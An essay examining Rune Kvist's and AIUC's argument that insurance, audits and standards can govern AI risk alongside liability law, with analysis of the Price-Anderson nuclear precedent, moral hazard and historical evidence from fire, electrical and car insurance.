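# Rune Kvist on Market Incentives and Government Regulation of AI

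## Kvist's case for insurance, audits and standards

Rune Kvist is the co-founder and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that does tasks such as answering customers or writing software with little supervision. Kvist studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. In 2022 he joined Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as its first product and commercial hire. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. He started AIUC with Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July of that year with $15 million from a funding round. The investor Nat Friedman led the round, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann took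 part.

Kvist argues that private insurers, auditors and standards bodies can respond to AI risk faster than legislators and can bind companies more firmly than voluntary promises do. He thinks government should set the liability rules (who must pay for harm) and cover the catastrophic losses that no insurer could. His company, AIUC, earns money when firms buy the kinds of certificates and policies he recommends. Some of his interviewers also have a stake in AIUC. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kvist and Dattani in November 2025 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, invested in its seed round. The Cosmos Institute, which published Kvist's account of his philosophical influences in *What Will You Build For*, has a venture arm that also backs the company.

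### The incentive flywheel

Kvist and his co-authors call their scheme the incentive flywheel because each part is supposed to reinforce the others. Dattani defined the parts in the joint interview. Insurance is financial protection through a contract that settles who pays when something goes wrong. A standard sets out best practice as written requirements. An audit is an outside check of whether a company meets those requirements. Underwriting, the "U" in AIUC, is the process by which an insurer judges a risk, decides whether to take it on, and sets the price and conditions.

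The process starts when a company has to pay for an AI system's mistake. One of Kvist's examples is Air Canada, whose website chatbot invented a refund policy; a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate the customer. Sellers of ordinary software promise little and pay little when it fails, but sellers of agents promise to do the work itself, and then, as Kvist put it in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), "there's a question of who's going to take the responsibility." Without insurance, the loss stays with the seller or with the bank or hospital that deployed the agent. Kvist argues that these firms already underwrite the risk every time they decide whether to deploy, mostly without the data to do it well.

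An insurer that covers a company's losses needs to tell good risks from bad ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a support chatbot handles 500,000 conversations a year and makes up a refund in 1 of every 1,000, at a cost of $200 each time. The expected loss is 500 × $200, or $100,000 a year, and the insurer has to charge more than that. A rival chatbot that fails in 1 of 10,000 conversations has an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer would like to offer the second company a far lower premium, but it asks for proof because both companies will call their chatbot the safe one.

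To provide the proof, AIUC audits a company by reading its internal policies, looking into its code, and checking for particular safeguards, such as a filter that compares the chatbot's answers with source documents before the customer sees them. Its testers then try to make the agent fail, a practice called red teaming, because a documented filter may not work. They draw their attacks from a database of real incidents and from research papers.

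A standard lets insurers compare companies that would otherwise each describe their security in their own terms. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, each of which calls for a written policy, a technical implementation, an operating process and quarterly outside testing. Corporate buyers can also use a seller's AIUC-1 report. Dattani described banks asking sellers of AI agents for it, much as they already ask software firms for SOC 2, a common security attestation.

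Insurance, standards and audits then reinforce each other. Companies comply with the standards to get cheaper cover. Insurers learn from claims which safeguards fail, and they have a reason to pay for better standards and stricter audits. Kvist and Dattani say they took this pattern from fire, electrical and car insurance.

Insurers normally use years of claims to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. AI has no such record, and Dattani said that a product built on historical data would fit the era before language models. AIUC uses red teaming instead. Testers count how often the agent fails, and insurers price each failure using what they know about the cost of data leaks and lawsuits. Dattani also described "parametric" policies, which pay a pre-agreed sum when a defined failure occurs, so that neither side has to go to court.

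The frequency estimate is the least reliable part, because red teamers are trying to break the agent and most customers aren't. An insurer has to guess the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate under attack. Attackers also adapt. Labenz cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human testers got past every defence they faced, and asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing. Kvist conceded that it is a judgement call, and said that in practice it depends on what buyers will pay for.

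### Faster than law, firmer than promises

The founders made their general case in a July 2025 essay, also titled "Underwriting Superintelligence". It compares the flywheel with legislation and voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that AI companies have no legal duty to keep.

Their first complaint about legislation is that it is slow. They cite the years spent drafting the EU's AI Act and the more than 1,000 AI bills in US states in 2025. The Act's history supports the complaint. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the law entered into force only in August 2024, with most of its duties still to come. Kvist told the Cosmos Institute that it was an open question whether the Act would take effect before superhuman AI arrives. The number of state bills is weaker evidence, since most bills never become law, and it shows a possible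 patchwork of rules more than slowness.

AIUC reviews its standard every quarter, a pace no parliament will match. But revisions only matter if insurers enforce them, and insurers have sometimes been slow to adapt. By Dattani's own account, insurers and their customers spent years in the 2000s suing each other over whether old policies covered computer failures, before cyber insurance became a separate product. He and Kvist expect the same ambiguity over AI and want to address it early so that insurance adapts faster this time, but so far this is mostly a plan.

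Market incentives that depend on buyers' worries will be slower to address harms that fall on everyone else. Kvist said that most of AIUC-1 was uncontroversial among the roughly 500 people his team consulted, and that the disputes concerned harm to society at large, such as whether a product helps people mount bigger cyberattacks. A company buying a customer-service agent doesn't worry about that. AIUC included such requirements anyway, reasoning that one bad incident could chill the whole industry. The decision may well have been right, but the founders made it on their own judgement, even though individual buyers weren't asking for it.

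The founders object to voluntary commitments because, they say, AI companies have broken safety promises and got away with it. An insurer changes this because it loses money when a client cuts corners, and it can respond by raising the premium, adding conditions or refusing to renew. Stan likewise thinks that actuaries pricing agent risk provide more concrete accountability than a voluntary code.

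This seems correct for a company that has bought a policy. But buying one is still voluntary, and AIUC has started with companies that build applications on other firms' models because, Dattani explained, they don't have balance sheets large enough to back big promises on their own. The large developers who train the most capable models do, and they are the ones critics mostly accuse of breaking safety commitments. So the mechanism is strongest for the application companies, to which the founders' complaint about broken promises applies least.

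Kvist has a partial answer. He describes insurers starting with losses in the millions or tens of millions of dollars and moving up to tens of billions as they gain confidence. He also notes that the big developers are themselves moving into agents. Corporate customers can also require insurance as a condition of purchase, but it is uncertain whether enough of them will. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, reported that start-up founders had mixed reactions to AIUC's certificate at its launch.

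### Progress, security and Hayek

The essay's other objection to regulation is that it would slow American developers and let China gain ground. The founders argue that insurers have a reason to be moderate. In Dattani's version, an insurer loses customers if it imposes pointless requirements and pays for the resulting claims if it imposes too few, so it has an incentive to settle between leaving developers alone and regulating them strictly from above.

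Kvist also rejects the idea that safety and speed are opposed. People in the technology industry often label themselves or each other "doomers", who expect advanced AI to end in disaster, or "accelerationists", who want it built as fast as possible. Kvist thinks both camps wrongly assume that security slows progress. His favourite comparison is to a racing driver who wears a helmet and seatbelt to take corners faster, but two of his other examples are stronger. ChatGPT depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models easier to steer, and it also made them worth using. In the second example, Kvist says the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back a generation, and he expects courts and voters to shut AI down in the same way if it causes a major disaster.

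The nuclear example supports Kvist's point that a developer who cares only about growth still has a reason to prevent accidents. The helmet example is more awkward for him, because a driver who uses the protection to go faster may end up no safer than before. The same can happen with AI. If certification halves the risk of each deployment and companies respond by deploying three times as many agents, total expected harm rises by half. Kvist would presumably accept that trade where the benefits are large, since he wants AI tutors for every child and AI doctors for every patient. Someone who fears a single irreversible accident would not, so the disagreement he calls a false dichotomy remains in that form.

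Kvist draws his economic reasoning from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist who argued in the 1940s that no central planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that prices convey it instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. Kvist applies this to risk, telling the Cosmos Institute that insurance premiums and standards process new information about it as it arrives, whereas regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law". If premiums jumped after a new kind of attack, every buyer would learn of the greater risk at once, without new legislation.

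That could become true of a mature market. Today's AI premiums are very different from Hayek's tin price, which reflects the independent judgements of many traders with money at stake. Kvist himself said in the joint interview that insurers do not know how to price AI risk, and a premium that relies on one company's red-team results reflects that company's opinion. The other arguments for the flywheel aren't especially Hayekian either. Kvist defended insurers by saying that their experts will price risk better than non-experts scattered across every enterprise. That is a decent argument for pooling knowledge in one place, because a firm that tests fifty agents can see patterns that no single bank can, but it supports a competent public regulator equally well.

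### The Moody's problem

Before 2008, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid Moody's and its competitors to rate them. An issuer that disliked its rating could go to another agency, and the agencies gave high grades to bonds that then failed. Labenz raised the comparison between AIUC and the rating agencies with Kvist and Dattani. It is a close comparison, because the company that builds an agent pays AIUC for certification every year. Kvist confirmed that the price ranges from five to six figures, depending on the product's size and risk. The audited company therefore pays for its own audit, whereas insurers funded the auditors in the earlier industries Dattani described.

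Kvist takes the worry seriously and lists Moody's among historical examples of private governance failing. He replies that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, while AIUC will share in the losses. According to Dattani, AIUC was to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers who carry the risk. The insurers would tie AIUC's pay to the underwriting result, roughly the premiums left over after claims, so AIUC would earn much less or nothing if claims were large.

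The strength of this incentive depends on the terms. Suppose AIUC charges $100,000 for certification, keeps a fifth of any underwriting profit (an invented share), and expects a weak agent's claims to exceed its premiums by $300,000. Passing the agent would cost AIUC $60,000 in lost insurance income but bring in $100,000 in fees, leaving it $40,000 better off. With a large enough profit share or a small enough fee, AIUC would lose money by passing the agent, and it could settle the question by publishing both figures. If claims have already wiped out the year's profit, however, passing another weak agent costs AIUC nothing, because on Dattani's description its pay can fall to zero but not below.

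Kvist added that after large losses insurers would drop AIUC and it would go out of business. For a young company that depends on a few insurers, this threat is probably the stronger restraint. It also relies on reputation, which he says failed to restrain Moody's. But insurers see claims come in and can drop AIUC at the next renewal, while the mortgage bonds took years to go bad.

None of this applies to a certificate that a company buys without an insurance policy. In July 2025, Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC* listed as a takeaway from its interview with Kvist that every AI agent will need both certification and insurance. By November, Dattani was saying that nearly every valuable use of AI needs third-party testing, but only the riskier ones need insurance. For the rest, AIUC collects the fee and bears no share of any loss, which is the same position Moody's is in.

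An agent's insurance may cover much less than its certificate does. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview Kvist gave that February, describes clients naming their three to five main risks and buying cover for those, while the standard had some 50 requirements. AIUC has a financial stake in testing the insured risks well, but only its reputation is at stake on the others. It also has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit, and Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* put the maximum cover at $50 million. Kvist also told his February interviewers that he expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data. If so, the company will depend most on certification fees in the years when its insurance income does least to keep it strict.

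More recent practice may be closing part of the gap. Lovable, whose agent writes software for people who mostly can't program, received its certificate in August 2026. Stan reported then that customers of a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. If AIUC sold every certificate with insurance as broad as the standard, the reply to the Moody's objection would be fairly good, and it would be better still if insurers paid for the audits.

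### Kvist's position in 2026

In his public statements in 2026, Kvist kept to his 2025 argument. In February he still gave government the role of insurer of last resort, and he also predicted that investors would come to trade catastrophe bonds covering AI losses too big for insurers. In September he appeared on the podcast Latent Space, in an episode titled "Underwriting Superintelligence: Backing Agents you can Sue". In *AIUC $40m*, a short commentary that cites the episode, Neely (2026) describes AIUC's premise as the idea that a lack of trust, not capability, holds back adoption. Kvist had put forward the same premise at the launch. Neely does not report any of his views on legislation, so the commentary is poor evidence of whether they have changed.

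AIUC has changed more than Kvist's argument has. It has raised $40 million, by Neely's account, and now has policies in force, which it only planned in 2025. Neely also repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, four times the largest loss AIUC offered to cover when it launched.

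## What Kvist asks of government and liability law

In an essay published in July 2025, Kvist and his co-founders give government five tasks. It should make clear who is liable when AI causes harm, require insurance against catastrophic risks, cover losses above a cap, turn proven measures into simpler rules, and lead on national security. Kvist also criticises regulation sharply. He objects that it is slow, and said in the same month that top-down regulation is "hard to get right", as Goldman reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025).

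Most of what Kvist asks of government fits his objection to laws that fix the technical details of safety, which go out of date. A law about who pays for harm doesn't specify safeguards, so it can stay the same while they change. He thinks markets complement law in that the law decides who bears a loss, while insurers work out which precautions to demand and keep revising them. He told the Cosmos Institute that he admires the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in whose scheme government supplies the "oversight and liability rules that make the market work". Kvist would have government turn safety measures into rules last, once insurers have found out what works and it has stopped changing.

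An insurer can't do much about some national security risks by raising a developer's premium. In the joint interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist worried that a country might attack a rival pre-emptively because its leaders believed AI would give one side a decisive advantage.

Compulsory insurance and the government backstop (a state promise to cover losses above what private insurers will pay) are harder for Kvist to achieve because both need legislation. A start-up can buy a policy and a certificate today, but the part of his plan that deals with catastrophes depends on legislatures, which he considers too slow.

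### The nuclear blueprint

His model for that part is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to get a commercial nuclear industry started. Kvist calls it "the blueprint" for insuring dangerous but valuable technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of a reactor takes on all liability to the public and must waive most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Kvist explained in the interview that the owner is liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore know whom to claim against, and insurers know whose conduct to watch.

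The money comes in two layers. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer can provide up to about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

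The $16 billion of "private coverage" that Kvist cites is private money, but insurers provide only about 3% of it. The rest is a promise by nuclear companies to pay for one another's accidents after they happen. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting it all would take more than six years.

Kvist also said in the interview that losses above roughly $15 billion would come "out of the government balance sheet". The act doesn't guarantee this. It protects the owner by capping the industry's liability, but victims would receive payment above the cap only if Congress approved it, and the act names no source for the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, likewise says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that Congress has to determine whether further relief is needed.

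Damage from a severe accident could far exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of compensation, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. No American accident has yet exceeded even the first layer, so neither the shared payments nor the vote in Congress has been tested in practice.

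### Who paid for Three Mile Island

The founders' essay is wrong that private insurance fully covered the cleanup after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Insurance did cover the harm to the public, which is a separate cost. Private insurers had $140 million available for that harm and, by the NRC's account, paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

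Price-Anderson doesn't cover cleaning up the reactor itself. The reactor's owner, General Public Utilities, had $300 million of property insurance for that. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), judged this coverage inadequate in *Greater Commitment Needed To Solve Continuing Problems At Three Mile Island* (1981). It found the company on the brink of insolvency, with about $600 million of cleanup still to fund.

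The founders' claim was nearly true for a while. In 1981 testimony, the GAO noted that insurance had paid almost all the cleanup costs so far. But the GAO expected the full cleanup to cost about $1.034 billion, more than three times the insurance coverage.

Pennsylvania's governor proposed sharing the remaining cleanup cost among the utility industry, the federal government, the owner and its customers, and two states, according to GAO's *The Cleanup Effort at Three Mile Island* (1982). Some federal money arrived as research funding. *Research and Development Related to Three Mile Island Unit 2 (TMI-2)* (Denton, 1986), an internal NRC memo, put the Energy Department's programme at $189 million, though the White House budget office had just cut the last $20 million. Only part of such funding reduced the owner's costs. In 1982 the GAO estimated that a $123 million federal commitment could offset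 at most $54 million of the company's spending.

The accident is still decent evidence for compulsory liability insurance, since families got money within days. But it gives little support to the idea that a private market will choose the right amount of cover, because the NRC afterward required owners to carry far more property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

### A safeguard nobody has reason to buy

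An invented example shows why the amount matters. A developer has $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would halve that chance. Each party's expected annual saving is 0.05% of the loss it would bear.

| Who bears the loss | Size of the loss | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $200 billion | $100 million |
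| The developer, uninsured | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Insurers with a compulsory $25 billion layer | $25 billion | $12.5 million |
| A government backstop for the rest | $175 billion | $87.5 million |

The safeguard would cost $50 million and gain society $100 million a year, so it is worth buying. The developer won't buy it, because it can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Weil (2026) argues more generally in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, that court awards beyond what a company is worth have no deterrent effect.

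The developer won't buy the insurance voluntarily either, because a fair premium for the $25 billion layer would be $25 million a year and its own expected loss without insurance is only $10 million. This is a good argument for Kvist's view that government should make catastrophe cover compulsory. But compulsory cover alone wouldn't give the developer enough financial reason to adopt the safeguard, which would cost it $50 million and save it $17.5 million, even if insurers passed on their whole saving as a discount and the developer's own assets stayed at risk above the layer.

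A charge for the backstop could close the gap. If government covered the remaining $175 billion and charged the developer for the expected loss, the fee would be $175 million a year without the safeguard and $87.5 million with it. Together with the $12.5 million discount from insurers, the developer would save $100 million and would buy the safeguard. The charge needn't be exact, because the total saving would still be about $56 million if officials gave only half the correct discount. A flat fee would fail because the developer would pay government the same amount with or without the safeguard.

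In the joint interview, Kvist described the cap and the backstop without mentioning a charge. Without one, a cap like Price-Anderson's could make the richest developers less careful. A developer with $300 billion in assets would buy the safeguard even without an insurance law, because it stands to lose the full $200 billion. If Congress capped its liability at $25 billion, the safeguard would save it $12.5 million instead of $100 million, and it would have no financial reason to keep the safeguard.

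Weil's partial answer to the gap between the insured layer and the full harm is that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security against model theft and closer monitoring of agents, are largely the ones that prevent catastrophes. In the example, insurers would have reason to reward the safeguard fully if it also prevented $37.5 million a year of ordinary claims. That seems plausible for monitoring, but less plausible for a safeguard whose only use is to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon, because customers don't file small claims for that kind of harm.

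Weil also argues that courts should award punitive damages for near misses. Suppose one near miss in 50 would have become the $200 billion catastrophe. Near misses would then occur in about 5% of years. The developer could pay an award of $4 billion for each, and its expected cost would be $200 million a year, the same as the full expected harm. But courts would need to learn of the near misses, and developers would have a strong reason to hide them.

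### Does insurance make developers careless?

Critics of Kvist's scheme worry that insurance will cause moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else pays for the loss. When the essay appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the account that posted it, "brdd", replied that insurers can leave the developer to pay part of each loss. The reply, which frontpage reproduces, uses "we" and gives no name.

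That works for frequent, moderate losses but does little for catastrophes. If the developer had to pay the first $1 billion itself, the safeguard would save it only $500,000 a year on that share. The premium matters more. Full insurance at a flat price would remove even the $5 million incentive for care that the developer had without insurance, while a price that reflected the safeguard would give it a $12.5 million incentive. So insurance can make a judgment-proof firm more careful, provided the insurer can see the safeguard and adjusts the premium for it.

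Trout (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from historical research in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, finding that insurance tends to reduce harm where the insured previously had too little reason to take care. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but did the research before joining. Trout argues that AI developers fit this description because they are racing one another and because each would pay the full cost of safety research that its competitors could use.

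An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer without the safeguard, but competition makes this difficult. A rival could drop the condition and charge $12.5 million more to cover the extra risk, and the developer would be $37.5 million better off switching. Dattani sees it as a strength of the market that insurers who demand too much lose customers, but here the insurer would lose the customer over a demand worth making.

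Nuclear insurers don't face this problem, because a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability cover. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) or, failing that, a compulsory joint pool. Either could insist on safeguards without losing members to a cheaper rival. This is a sensible reading of the nuclear precedent, but it has little to do with the competing prices that Kvist admires in Hayek.

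Trout also warns that insurers sometimes gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That made insurers less likely to have to pay a claim, but it also made the next attack harder to prevent. Liability without proof of fault, together with duties to disclose incidents, would remove much of the incentive to do this. Clarifying who is liable, the first task on Kvist's list, can therefore affect whether insurers improve safety.

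Assigning liability is also harder for AI than for reactors. A reactor has one licensed operator, whereas an AI agent may involve a model developer, a company that built the application, and a bank that deployed it. The developer would have less reason to make the model safe if the law put all liability on the bank, and the bank might deploy the agent carelessly if the developer were liable for everything.

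### Pricing a loss that has never happened

The example assumed that everyone knew the chance of disaster was 0.1%, but nobody knows the actual chance. Kvist conceded in the interview that the size and frequency of the largest AI losses are unknown because they haven't happened yet. If insurers and officials both put the chance at 0.01%, the safeguard would appear to save only $10 million a year, and even a well-designed charge wouldn't lead the developer to buy the safeguard.

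Kvist first replies that someone always bears the risk, whether or not anyone has priced it. This is true and a good answer to anyone who would wait for better data. The public bears most of the risk of a catastrophe, and can't decline it or ask for a discount. But the reply doesn't show that an insurer would price the risk accurately.

His second reply is that insurers can work up from small losses to large ones. That experience will help with frequent failures but won't help much with rare ones. At a 0.1% yearly risk, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is about 98%, and at half that risk it is about 99%. Two decades of clean records would hardly help an insurer tell a developer with the safeguard from one without it, though they might make the insurer feel more confident about both.

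The best evidence for Kvist's position comes from nuclear power. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers, with very little data, estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be roughly the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. But AI is changing much faster than reactors did, and Trout accepts that this is a real problem for insurers. Weil argues that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, not the exact probability of an incident, and that it can charge more where a system is hard to evaluate. A developer could then lower its premium by letting outsiders examine its models.

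Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI catastrophes at any price. Trout writes that they don't want to insure this risk and that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for their existing lawsuits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers limited terrorism cover or left the market, and government had to step in. A law that made catastrophe insurance compulsory might therefore also have to ensure that insurers offer it, perhaps by forcing them into a joint pool.

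Weil thinks the most serious limit, even with a willing insurer, is the insurer's capital. A large enough loss would bankrupt the insurer too, so the premium won't reflect risks beyond that amount. Weil would keep public oversight for those risks. The Hacker News reply accepted a version of this for human extinction, which no payout can compensate, but maintained that the audits and standards insurers enforce would reduce the danger.

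### Safe harbours and compulsory insurance

A safe harbour shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. California's SB 813 would have created one for AI developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. In the joint interview, Dattani, not Kvist, gave the founders' view of the bill. He liked policies that create a market for outside oversight, but he thought SB 813 failed to make companies own the risks they create. He also didn't want safe harbours with "too many free passes".

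His objection is sound. A developer shielded from liability has reason to meet the standard that earns the shield but no financial reason to do more, even if it discovers a cheap precaution that the standard omits. It would also have less need for the insurance that AIUC arranges, so the founders have a commercial reason to oppose the shield as well as a principled one.

SB 813 had failed by late July 2026, according to Weil, though similar bills were likely to return. By then Connecticut had enacted a milder scheme as part of a broad AI law. In a multi-year pilot, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies against the state's safety goals. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't shield it completely. Virginia had told a state commission to study the model. The FRONTIER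 Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House that month, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

Connecticut's version largely resolves Dattani's objection, since a certified company remains liable. Weil's objection that developers typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such schemes still applies. AIUC's certificates have the same weakness when they come without insurance. Licensing is supposed to keep the verifiers honest, but Weil points out that private verifiers were justified by the government's lack of expertise, and a government able to catch lenient ones would have much of that expertise.

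Weil would instead make frontier developers carry liability insurance, with no immunity in return. The insurer would do the verification itself or hire specialists, and would bear the loss if it judged badly. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and answer for false ones. This is close to what the founders propose in their essay, but it would start with the large developers, whom AIUC's voluntary market has been slowest to reach.

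Weil argues that government could run this system without AI expertise, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. But setting the minimum requires judging how likely the catastrophe is and how much the safeguard would help. In the example, with no charge for the backstop, no one would buy the safeguard if the minimum were $25 billion, and insurers' savings would match its cost only at $100 billion.

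## Evidence from earlier technologies and from AI insurance so far

Kvist's evidence that insurers can make a dangerous technology safer comes mostly from history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe a "tried and true playbook" that worked for house fires in colonial Philadelphia, then for electrical appliances, then for cars. Insurers did valuable safety work in all three cases, but public rules also contributed, most of all to car safety.

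### Fire and electricity

Benjamin Franklin helped found the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that it was the country's first fire insurer, that it created building codes and sent inspectors to check them, and that the city's population grew tenfold "over that decade". In the op-ed, the tenfold growth takes a century, which is much closer to the truth. An earlier insurer had opened in Charleston in the 1730s, though a great fire ruined it in 1740. The core of Kvist's account is right, since the Contributionship inspected houses before insuring them and charged more for the riskier ones, but its rules bound only its policyholders.

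Under one of those rules, adopted in 1781, the company stopped insuring houses with trees in front because the trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later a rival, the Mutual Assurance Company, opened and insured such houses for a higher premium. Owners could reasonably choose to pay more to keep their trees, but their neighbours, whose houses might also burn, had no say in that choice.

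According to the op-ed, Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". But in a 1735 letter to the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, Franklin proposed that the mayor license chimney sweeps and that a sweep pay the fine if a chimney caught fire soon after cleaning. In his autobiography, he credited volunteer fire companies, the first of which he had started in 1736, with keeping the city from losing more than a house or two at a time. Pennsylvania law had also required householders to keep fire buckets since the 1690s.

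Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products, is better evidence for Kvist's argument. He dates it to 1900, but William Merrill began testing in Chicago in 1894. Fire insurers paid for the tests because they had a direct interest in knowing which wires and fittings started fires, and no government agency could have done the work then. Cities and states later spread the results by adopting the National Electrical Code, first issued in 1897, as law, and federal workplace rules now require a recognised laboratory to approve many kinds of electrical equipment.

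Kvist could also cite UL in reply to the Moody's objection, though he hasn't done so. Manufacturers came to pay for UL's tests, as AI companies pay AIUC, and the UL mark has kept its value for a century, probably in part because a faulty appliance tends to fail soon and leave evidence.

### Who made cars safer

Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and the op-ed credits its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags with helping to cut deaths per mile by 90% over the twentieth century. The 90% figure is accurate, as the Centers for Disease Control put the rate at 18 deaths per 100 million miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. But the rate had already fallen about 70%, to a little over 5, by the time the institute was founded. Better roads, driver licensing and medical care all helped. After 1959 the rate stopped improving for some years, and it was about 5.5 in 1966.

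That year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let a federal agency set binding standards for new cars. From 1966 to 1997 the rate fell by another 69%. Roads and medicine also kept improving, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused the fall. Charles Kahane's 2015 study for the federal road-safety agency provides stronger evidence. He estimated the lives saved by each safety technology, which totaled about 613,000 between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts accounting for more than half. Federal standards covered most of these technologies, though manufacturers had fitted some of them earlier. State laws from 1984 onward also got more people to wear seat belts.

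The institute began publishing its best-known crash ratings in 1995, when the death rate was already about 1.7 and the federal government had been rating cars since the late 1970s. The ratings have probably done more good in this century than in the twentieth, which the op-ed describes. Kvist also told Goldman that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." Independent bodies do test cars, but under American law the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal standards.

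Insurers fought for airbag regulation when the market moved too slowly for them. General Motors offered airbags in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves, but the Reagan administration repealed the order in 1981 before it took effect. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the repeal was arbitrary, partly because the administration had never considered requiring airbags alone. The government issued a new rule in 1984, and Congress later made airbags compulsory.

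State Farm had a financial interest in fewer injuries, as Kvist's theory predicts, and millions of policies to price, but it still went to court for a federal mandate. Trout, writing alone, says that insurers lobbied for airbag "mandates", a word missing from the version written with Kvist and Dattani. Why You Should Join, a recruiting newsletter that profiled AIUC, likewise lists building codes and seat-belt mandates alongside UL and the crash ratings. This history fits a partnership between insurers and regulators well, but gives little support to the idea that insurers can replace regulators.

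### Studies of insurance and harm

Kvist's three cases show that insurers can improve safety, but not how often they do, because he chose cases that had gone well. By contrast, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed more than 100 people in the business of insuring company directors for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered.

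Trout also cites workers' compensation. States made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, but machinery and working conditions also changed greatly in those years. Price Fishback (1987) compared coal mine deaths across states between 1903 and 1930 and found that they rose where workers' compensation replaced the older negligence rules. Miners worked alone and out of sight, so owners often found it cheaper to pay claims than to supervise the work. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found the opposite effect in American workplaces in the 1980s. They estimated that deaths on the job would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. By then large employers' premiums depended on their own claims, which gave them a reason to prevent accidents.

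Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that insuring more drivers increased traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. They estimated the effect from changes in state law between 1970 and 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. The finding is compatible with the institute's good work, because an industry can fund research that saves lives while its policies make customers a little more careless.

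Cyber insurance is the closest test, since it also involves fast-changing software and attackers who adapt. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 American policies and found that many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on a company's revenue or assets. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for particular security measures. After ransomware losses climbed around 2020, insurers became much stricter. Trout reports that they now agree on requiring a second proof of identity at login and intruder-detection software on each machine, and that they scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

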